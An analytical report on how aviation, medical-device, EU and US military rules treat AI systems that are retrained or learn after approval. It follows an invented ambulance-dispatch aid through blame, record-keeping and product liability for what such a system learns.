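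Somebody also has to decide beforehand which results would stop the release. Goodman and colleagues' system cannot directly measure its accuracy on live data, because nobody has labelled the data yet. Their monitor uses the system's confidence as a substitute and can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. In their tests, confidence and accuracy tended to rise and fall together. Confidence is therefore a reasonable early warning, but a model can be wrong with high confidence, so a dispatch service should also count reviewed errors.

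Testing a new version takes a month, with 15 days of shadow running and 15 days on a tenth of the calls, which is too long to leave a known danger in place. An urgent repair should therefore be as narrow as possible. Two people can check a rule that closes one bridge at night in an evening, and they can test it on every stored call that involves the bridge. The rule then keeps crews off the bridge while a retrained model that fixes the same fault goes through the month of testing.

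## Which changes regulators allow after approval

Even a simple repair, such as a rule that closes one bridge at night, may need official permission before an ambulance service can use it. Official approval of a safety-critical product normally covers one version, and regulators deal with later changes in three main ways:

- They approve only locked versions, so every new version needs its own assurance.
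- They approve a set of future changes along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.
- They allow a system to learn in use but require new tests once learning has changed it.

Aviation regulators have so far kept to locked versions. The FDA also approves medical devices together with planned changes. The European Union's AI Act allows changes agreed in advance and requires a new assessment for other substantial changes. A US military directive requires new tests after a system learns.

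### Aviation: locked versions

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in July 2024, treats the two very differently.

A manufacturer of learned AI may collect data from flights, retrain the model and release an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA recognises that this limits how often manufacturers can update, and that data from service can quickly reveal a fault and how urgent the repair is. It therefore wants the checks on a revision to match the risk, but leaves the methods to later guidance.

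The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning AI, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. That might require new regulations, for example on continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The agency made this a low priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, which means until at least the second half of 2027.

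EASA sets a similar limit. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning. Aviation engineers also give each part of a system an assurance level based on how severe its failures could be, and EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning at the most demanding levels. The paper is not binding, but it shows manufacturers what EASA is likely to expect.

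EASA has since published two proposals. One is the draft third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning to the methods covered. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, and EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation, so the addition does not amount to permission to learn in flight. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft would let systems gather real-world data in "shadow operations", which sound much like the shadow running that an ambulance service could use.

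The other proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025 and would bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training website, lists online learning among the proposal's exclusions, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

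Under an exclusion of this kind, a manufacturer could still propose to EASA a system that learns in operation, but it would have no published method of showing that the system is safe. Most manufacturers would probably freeze the model instead.

Repairs other than retraining also need a safety assessment, at least in European air traffic control. According to EASA's concept paper, organisations that provide air traffic services must assess the safety of any change to their equipment, software, procedures or staff. If an aid kept routing aircraft towards a closed runway, a handwritten rule against it would count as such a change. The rule should be far easier to assess than a retrained model, because it affects only one runway and an engineer can read it.

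### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

The FDA also reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to change an approved device generally has to make a new submission. Since 2022, however, US law has allowed manufacturers to describe future changes when they first apply, in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviews together with the device.

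The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. For an invented drug-dosing aid, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer may retrain the dosing model on records from new patients. The inputs, the drug and the intended patients stay the same.
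- **Modification protocol.** Each retraining uses at least 2,000 new patients, and none of them may also appear in the test data. A new version passes if 95 percent of its doses fall within the range that a panel of specialists accepts, and if it does no worse than the old version for patients with kidney disease. One hospital receives it first.
- **Impact assessment.** Retraining should improve doses for groups that were rare in the original data. It could also teach the model one hospital's bad habits, which the manufacturer controls by limiting each hospital's share of the records.

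The protocol makes advance approval possible because it lets the FDA review the procedure for retraining the model and the results required for its release. The FDA cannot review the retrained model itself in advance because nobody yet knows what its parameters will be.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress in a law firm's summary that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. If a new version of the dosing aid reached only 94 percent, the manufacturer could not lower the pass mark to release it. It would have to improve the model or go back to the FDA.

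#### Manual and automatic changes

A plan can cover manual changes, where people review the new version before release, and automatic ones, where the software changes itself. Automatic changes are harder to justify because the software has to carry out the whole protocol. Although it can count patients and compare error rates, it cannot convene a panel of specialists to judge doses. The dosing aid's manufacturer would need a test based on data that arrive automatically, such as blood levels measured the next day, and even these would not show whether a doctor had a good reason for choosing another dose.

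Permission for some automatic changes would not cover any others. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", for new uses or for replacing the model without restriction.

Frequent changes also make version control more important. If a hospital reports three dangerous doses, for example, the manufacturer needs to know whether they all came from the same version. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* emphasises that manufacturers should document every change so that regulators can trace it, and publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required results.

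#### A device retrained under its plan

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how this works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers retrained the locked model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the first. The developers used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

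The fixed targets protect against bio-creep, the build-up of small permitted losses in performance. The subgroup check protects against it less well because it compares each version only with the previous one. Fibresolve's model is locked between releases, so it is an example of planned retraining rather than of a device that learns by itself.

#### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not want to retrain. The figure probably understates recent use, since the FDA authorised no plans until the third quarter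 of 2023.

Information about the 43 plans was incomplete. Of the plans, 72 percent included an impact assessment, and the same share had all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way to notify users. Among the plans with a notification method, 70 percent used changes to the label or instructions, and only 33 percent used a message in the device's interface. A doctor who has used an aid for a year is unlikely to reread the instructions, so many users may not notice that the aid has changed.

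Many medical decision aids need no plan because the FDA does not regulate them as devices. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software meets certain other criteria. Developers of such an aid could retrain it every night without asking the FDA. The exemption depends on professionals checking the advice, but the evidence on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they always do.

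### The EU AI Act: planned changes and feedback loops

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. These include AI for dispatching emergency services, so the ambulance service's aid would be one of them. Before such a system goes into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

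The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if both of these are true:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters its intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) adds that changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach but is far less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider has to describe the planned changes, and that EU medical device law has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. A company that sells a diagnostic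 aid in Europe may therefore have to judge the same update by two tests.

The missing detail matters because it determines which retraining needs a new assessment. Almost any retraining would avoid one if providers only had to write "we will retrain the model to improve its accuracy", but none would if they had to state the new parameters in advance. A workable description probably has to specify the permitted data, the fixed inputs and the minimum results, as an FDA plan does.

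Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will distort future inputs, and take suitable measures against any remaining loops. For a hospital aid whose successful warnings look like false alarms, this could mean recording which patients were treated because of a warning.

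It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that stays frozen in use while its developers retrain it every week, because one could argue that such a system does not "continue to learn". But the hospital's records would distort weekly retraining in the same way as continuous learning, so it would be odd for the duty to depend on who starts the training.

None of this binds providers yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. The provider of a dispatch aid carries out the conformity assessment itself. A repeat assessment is therefore much faster than an application to a regulator, but no one independent of the provider has to check the new version before its release.

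### Learning in use, with new tests

US military policy on autonomous weapons comes closest to permitting learning in use. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires retesting when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to confirm that it still has its safety features and works as intended. The directive governs weapon systems, so it would not normally apply to a tool that only helps officers plan.

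Such a rule is easy to follow if a system learns in occasional steps, but hard to apply if every new case changes the model. If the dispatch aid learned from ten overrides a day, it would change 150 times during a 15-day test, and the results would come from a mixture of versions that no longer exist. To get a usable result, the service would have to stop the learning, which would make the aid a locked system until the test ended.

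The alternative, which the FAA suggests, is to assure the learning process instead of each version. That would require reliable limits on what learning can do, and the existing methods for setting them, such as verified fallback controllers and statistical approval rules, are hard to apply to ambulance dispatch.

### The closed bridge under each regime

Suppose that a regulator has to approve the dispatch aid, and that the developers want to stop it from proposing the bridge at night. They could write a rule that blocks the bridge, retrain the model with the closing times as a new input, or let the model learn from each override by itself. This is how the three approaches would treat those repairs:

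| Repair | Locked versions only | Changes agreed in advance | Learning in use, with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that blocks the bridge at night | New version, but evidence about the model still holds | Permitted that night if the plan covers road closures | New version, with tests of the rule |
| Model retrained with closing times as an input | New version that needs full assurance | Permitted after the agreed tests if the plan covers new inputs | New version that needs full testing |
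| Model that learns from each override | Not permitted | Permitted only if the plan covers automatic changes and the software can run the tests | Permitted, but each change calls for another test |

Agreeing on changes in advance is the fastest route only if the developers predicted the right kind of repair. A typical plan might cover retraining on new trips with the same inputs, but that repair cannot work here because a model without the closing times cannot learn when the bridge is closed. Both useful repairs would fall outside the plan, so the developers would have to ask the regulator whether they need a new application.

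The aid proposes crossing the closed bridge about twice a night, or about 60 times during a month of testing. If a new application added 90 days, the total would rise to about 240. Dispatchers who catch 80 percent of these errors would miss about 12 during the month of testing and 48 over the full 120 days.

Under the AI Act, the rule would probably not be a substantial modification, even if nobody had planned it, because it does not change the aid's purpose and blocking a closed road seems unlikely to put the aid in breach of the Act's requirements. The retrained model's status is less certain, because retraining can change any of the model's answers and therefore its overall accuracy.

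Developers could reduce the problem by including urgent restrictions in the plan from the start. For example, the plan might allow them to block any road, drug or route at any time, as long as they test the restriction on stored cases and tell the regulator within a day. Restrictions are easier to approve in advance than other changes because they only remove options, although a road closure entered with the wrong time could leave the aid with no route to offer.

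### Rare disasters and known faults

The best argument for strict rules is that the worst failures are too rare for quick tests to find. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), statistical testing alone is not enough to satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can show that a model is right for every possible input. In aviation, an "extremely improbable" event is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure is this rare, from flight experience alone, would take about three billion hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 100 years to fly that many hours.

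Engineers can prove some properties mathematically instead. The same paper mentions Reluplex, a program that other researchers used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. But such a proof applies only to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after every retraining.

Wide use makes a rare failure more dangerous. If an updated dispatch aid makes a fatal recommendation once in 10,000 calls, one service with 200 calls a day will have one about every 50 days. If 500 such services install the update on the same night, they will have about ten a day between them. A locked version can contain such a fault too, but its users have had longer to find it.

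People who favour faster updates reply that strict rules account for the harm an update might do but not the harm the old version is already doing. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. EASA seems to be moving slightly in this direction. According to mefby, the draft concept paper would give credit for a "net safety benefit", so an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic.

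A simple comparison shows what the disagreement turns on. Waiting for tests costs:

h × T

Here h is the daily harm from the known fault and T is the number of days the tests take. Releasing at once has an expected cost of:

p × H × D

In this expression, p is the chance that the update contains a serious new fault that tests would have caught, H is the daily harm from that fault, and D is the number of days before someone notices it.

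In the bridge example, dispatchers miss 0.4 errors a day, so they would miss 12 during 30 days of testing. Suppose a retrained model has a 10 percent chance of a new fault that causes five missed errors a day for 14 days. Releasing it at once would then cause an expected 7 missed errors, fewer than the 12 during testing, so the service should not wait. But if each new error does ten times as much harm as a wasted trip to the bridge, the expected harm equals that of 70 wasted trips, and the service should test first.

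The two sides therefore disagree mainly about H, which nobody can measure before the fault appears. Someone who has investigated air crashes tends to assume it could be enormous. A doctor who sees an aid make the same mistake every day has good evidence about h but can only guess at H.

The service can deal with the bridge without settling the argument. A rule that only blocks the bridge might have a 1 percent chance of a fault as bad as the retrained model's. Its expected harm would be 0.7, or 7 if the errors were ten times as harmful, so releasing it at once is better in both cases. Once the rule is in place, h falls almost to zero, and waiting to release the retrained model does very little harm.

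Other faults cannot be fixed with a short rule. Suppose the aid gives too low a priority to women having heart attacks, because its training records mostly describe men's symptoms. Any short rule that corrected this would also send urgent ambulances to thousands of people who have nausea or back pain for other reasons. If one woman a week comes to harm, about four would be harmed during a month of testing and another 13 during a further 90 days of review.

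Those who favour strict rules would answer that the service can switch off the aid's priority scores until the new version passes. This is often right, but other patients would lose any benefit they get from the scores. The Swedish trial suggests that dispatchers choose the right patient somewhat more often when they can see a model's suggestion. The service could instead leave the scores on and tell every dispatcher the same day to question a low score for a woman with chest pain, breathlessness or nausea. This would require no software change, but dispatchers would have to remember the warning on a busy night.

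## Who answers for what a system has learned

If a dispatcher forgets such a warning and a woman dies, people will ask who was responsible. They may mean any of three questions:

- Who has to explain how the decision came about?
- Who deserves blame for it?
- Who pays compensation?

Who is to blame for an accident, who must explain it and who must pay for the harm are separate questions, and the answers can be different people. If a hire car's brakes fail without warning and the driver hits a cyclist, the driver deserves no blame, the hire company has to explain how it maintained the car, and an insurer pays. All three questions are harder to answer when a system has learned the harmful behaviour, because nobody wrote it or chose it.

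### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines the question of blame has no answer. He treats moral and legal responsibility mostly together, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
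2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the maker to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour after it has left the maker, in response to people and events that the maker cannot predict. The maker therefore lacks both foresight and control over what it learns.
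4. Often the operator cannot supervise the machine either, because it has more information or works too fast.
5. Therefore nobody has enough control over what the machine has learned to be justly responsible for it.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. For the third premise, he imagines a lift system that keeps learning an office building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lifts learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work. He adds that society cannot do without such machines, and concludes that morality and law need a new way to deal with them.

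The third premise is true of any particular error, since nobody could have known that the lifts would strand that executive on that day. But a maker who lets a machine learn by trial and error knows that it will make errors and can often estimate how many. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, because people blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though she cannot know which child will step into the road.

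The fourth premise applies only partly to decision aids. Matthias dismisses having an expert check each output, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available. A dispatch centre has a trained person at every desk, but that person may have only seconds to judge a recommendation.

### The choice to let a system learn

Critics object that somebody chose to put the machine to work and had full control over that choice. Matthias anticipates this objection and replies that a lift maker who hides the dangers may be responsible for selling the lifts, but that this is different from being responsible for a particular failure. He adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

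The first half of Matthias's reply is right. If an ambulance service took every reasonable precaution, its decision to use a learning aid may have been a good one even though a patient later died. The second half is weaker today. Matthias thought that training and operation could not stay separate if machines were to be useful, but with a design like Goodman and colleagues' Navy prototype, a service can let its aid learn every night and still decide when dispatchers start using the updated version.

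Another objection is that organisations can assign duties before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines an example from general-purpose AI (models with many uses). Companies that follow the code must decide who holds each of four responsibilities for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An ambulance service could similarly name one person to review overrides, another to approve updates and a third with the power to roll them back.

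Matthias's first premise suggests the reply that naming a person does not give that person control. A manager who must approve a new version every five hours based on one accuracy figure has little control over what the aid has learned, so by naming that manager the service would only have chosen in advance whom to blame.

This is a good reason to assign duties carefully, but it doesn't show that assigning them is pointless. The code also requires companies to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. The EU AI Act's *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing them have competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies not to rely on an organisational chart. They need evidence of who reviews the system,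 what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the problem goes next.

### Two dispatchers and one bad lesson

In this invented case, the ambulance service retrains its aid every day on the latest overrides. The bridge is closed at night, so the quickest route across the river is the tunnel, which takes 14 minutes. On Monday night a dispatcher called Ruth misreads the date on a maintenance notice and believes the tunnel is closed. She rejects the tunnel route six times and sends crews by a hill road that takes 24 minutes.

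The aid learns from her overrides. On Tuesday night it proposes the hill road for a man who is bleeding heavily, and a dispatcher called Omar accepts the route. The man dies. His doctors think he would probably have lived if the crew had arrived ten minutes earlier.

Ruth has to explain why she rejected the tunnel, and she deserves some blame for Monday's slow journeys. She deserves little blame for Tuesday's death if nobody had told her that the aid would learn from her overrides the next day. Even if she knew, she could reasonably have expected someone to check them. A dispatcher who had invented the closure would deserve far more blame, although the training program would have treated those overrides the same way.

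Omar could have rejected the route. The aid had proposed the tunnel every night for months, so the hill road might have made him suspicious. But he had about ten seconds, a new route often means the aid has information about a blockage, and nobody had announced an update. He would deserve more blame if his screen had marked the advice as new and he had ignored it.

The developers could have known that some dispatcher would make a mistake like Ruth's misreading of a notice, even if they could not have predicted hers. At the rates assumed earlier, dispatchers override the aid about 18 times a day, and more than half of those overrides are wrong. An experienced colleague could have reviewed them all in an hour and a half a day, at five minutes each. A simple program could also have flagged that one person had rejected the same road six times. Because the developers could have foreseen the risk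 and guarded against it with little effort, they deserve more blame than either dispatcher.

The manager who approved the update saw that accuracy on 3,000 stored calls had risen from 95.0 to 95.2 percent. The update had fixed errors on 18 calls and introduced errors on 12, all of them night trips through the tunnel. If she had a list of those calls and did not read it, she deserves much of the blame. If the developers gave her only the overall accuracy, most of that blame belongs to them. A manager who approved an update despite her own testers' doubts, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would have even less excuse.

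The ambulance service, as the employer, chose daily updates and decided how many people would check them. If the developers had asked for a reviewer and the service had refused to pay for one, the service would deserve much of the blame that otherwise falls on the developers. The service also has to explain the death to the family, who called an ambulance and have probably never heard of the company that made the software.

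Matthias's gap does not arise in this case, because several people took risks they could have foreseen and reduced. It would arise if everyone had been careful. Suppose a reviewer had thrown out Ruth's overrides, but correct feedback about another road had still changed the advice about the tunnel in a way no reasonable test would have caught. Nobody would then deserve blame for the death.

People already accept that nobody can be to blame for some ordinary accidents. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. But this excuse weakens when the same kind of accident keeps happening. After a third such death, the service has some idea how often its updates kill someone, and if it carries on unchanged, it does so knowingly.

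### The moral crumple zone

An investigation of the man's death could easily stop at Omar, because the log shows that he pressed "accept". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over what the system did. The comparison is with the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes a moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

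The person nearest to an accident can also be at fault. Waymo's remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, but an investigator who stopped there would not learn why the car needed help. In their account of the X-15 crash, Barshi and colleagues looked well beyond the pilot's own error.

Rapid retraining exposes a second person to blame for the system's errors. Once investigators trace the bad route to Monday's feedback, they will find Ruth's name on all six overrides. If dispatchers learn that they can be blamed for an override after somebody dies, they will probably override less, and the developers will lose corrections they need. The service could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest override, but it should still record who made each one, because otherwise nobody could find and remove a bad batch.

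### Reconstructing a recommendation

By the time anyone investigates, the aid may no longer propose the hill road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the task becomes harder as systems become more complex. In the tunnel case, five records would provide most of that account:

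| Record | What it would show about Omar's call |
|---|---|
| Model version | Tuesday's update produced the advice |
| Inputs | The aid's map listed the tunnel as open |
| Feedback used in training | Six rejections of the tunnel, all by Ruth on one night |
| Test results | Twelve stored tunnel calls had gone from right to wrong |
| Approver's name, and what she saw | A manager approved the update on the basis of an average |

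An investigator could then replay Omar's call on Monday's version. If that version proposes the tunnel, the update changed the advice. She could then repeat Tuesday's training without Ruth's six overrides. If the retrained version proposes the tunnel, those overrides almost certainly caused the bad advice. Training usually involves random choices, so the developers should save those too, or the investigator will have to repeat the training several times to be sure.

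Developers already have tools to trace how a model was produced. The appliedAI Institute describes how teams can give every dataset and training run its own identifier, which lets them reconstruct the whole process.

The AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and for dispatch aids this duty starts on 2 December 2027. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use, but the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A log might therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing whose feedback trained a version. Separate technical documentation must cover the data, training and tests, and a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for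 developers to keep it up to date.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the company that provides the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The ambulance service must do the same. The period also has to suit the system's purpose, and six months looks too short for a dispatch aid, because the man's family might not learn for a year that his ambulance took a longer route because of an update.

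Frequent updates increase the number of records to keep. A service that released a version every five hours would have about 1,750 a year. If each were one gigabyte, a year's versions would still fit on a two-terabyte disk. For a much larger model, developers could instead store the feedback and training settings and rebuild a version when someone asks for it.

At 200 calls a day, an aid that learned from every case would go through 73,000 versions a year. The developers could save one copy each night and log the day's cases in order, then recover the version Omar used by loading the previous night's copy and replaying the cases up to his call. If each version starts from the parameters of the one before, any bad feedback in Ruth's overrides may still influence the aid a year later, even if the log has been deleted. The service should therefore keep feedback for as long as any version that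 learned from it, even indirectly, stays in use.

It is harder to ensure that an approver's name on a release means they reviewed it carefully. Spending an hour on each of 1,750 releases would be a full-time job. If the approver spent only five minutes on each, their signature would show little more than that they were on duty.

### Liability for a product that keeps learning

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, no. 2024/2853) requires manufacturers to pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they were careful, so compensation does not have to wait for agreement about blame. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including cloud software, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An ambulance service that developed an aid for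 its own use could also count as a manufacturer.

An aid is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A bad recommendation does not automatically make it defective, because nobody can expect a dispatch aid to be right every time. An aid that sends every night call by a longer route because one dispatcher misread a notice would probably be defective. The developer might argue that a route is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. That argument looks weak when the software calculates the route itself, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new law.

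#### Learning and updates

Under the directive, a court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Unlike Matthias's argument, this separates payment from blame, so a company could have to pay even if its developers could not have foreseen what the aid would learn.

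Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer who can still send updates has that control. The developer in the tunnel case retrains the aid every day, so it could not defend itself by arguing that the aid was sound when the service bought it.

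Leaving a known fault in place can also be expensive, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This is sensible, since developers might otherwise delay a repair for fear of admitting a fault.

A manufacturer can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Countries may remove this defence for some kinds of product. It would be unlikely to help here, because the defect showed on 12 calls in the developer's own test.

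An aid placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. If continued learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats the modified aid as a new product and the ten-year limit on claims starts again, but routine updates do not restart it. Since changes planned in advance are not substantial under the AI Act, an older aid that its developer retrains under such a plan may stay under the old rules for years.

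#### Evidence

The family still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which would be very difficult for anyone outside the company. If they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the test results and the training feedback. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

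Courts also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. The AI Act's logging duty for dispatch aids will not support this presumption until December 2027. If the case is still too technical to prove after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

#### Who else might pay

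The directive makes it harder for a manufacturer to shift blame onto operators. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice telling dispatchers to check every route would not protect the developer. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, which includes predictable lapses of concentration. Automation bias is well known, so the developer should have expected it. Ruth's and Omar's mistakes do not reduce what the developer owes the family, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the ambulance service.

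Claims against the ambulance service for poor supervision fall under national law, and the family may have to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. A leading centre-right member answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is only a partial answer, because the Act sets duties and penalties but does not give an injured person a claim for compensation.

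The product liability directive also works through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany published its law in October. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the directive. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In many states a claim about faulty design is close to a negligence claim, so the family might have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. They would probably obtain evidence more easily, because American claimants can usually demand a company's internal records before trial. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports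 that lawmakers proposed new safeguards for AI over the summer and early autumn of 2026.
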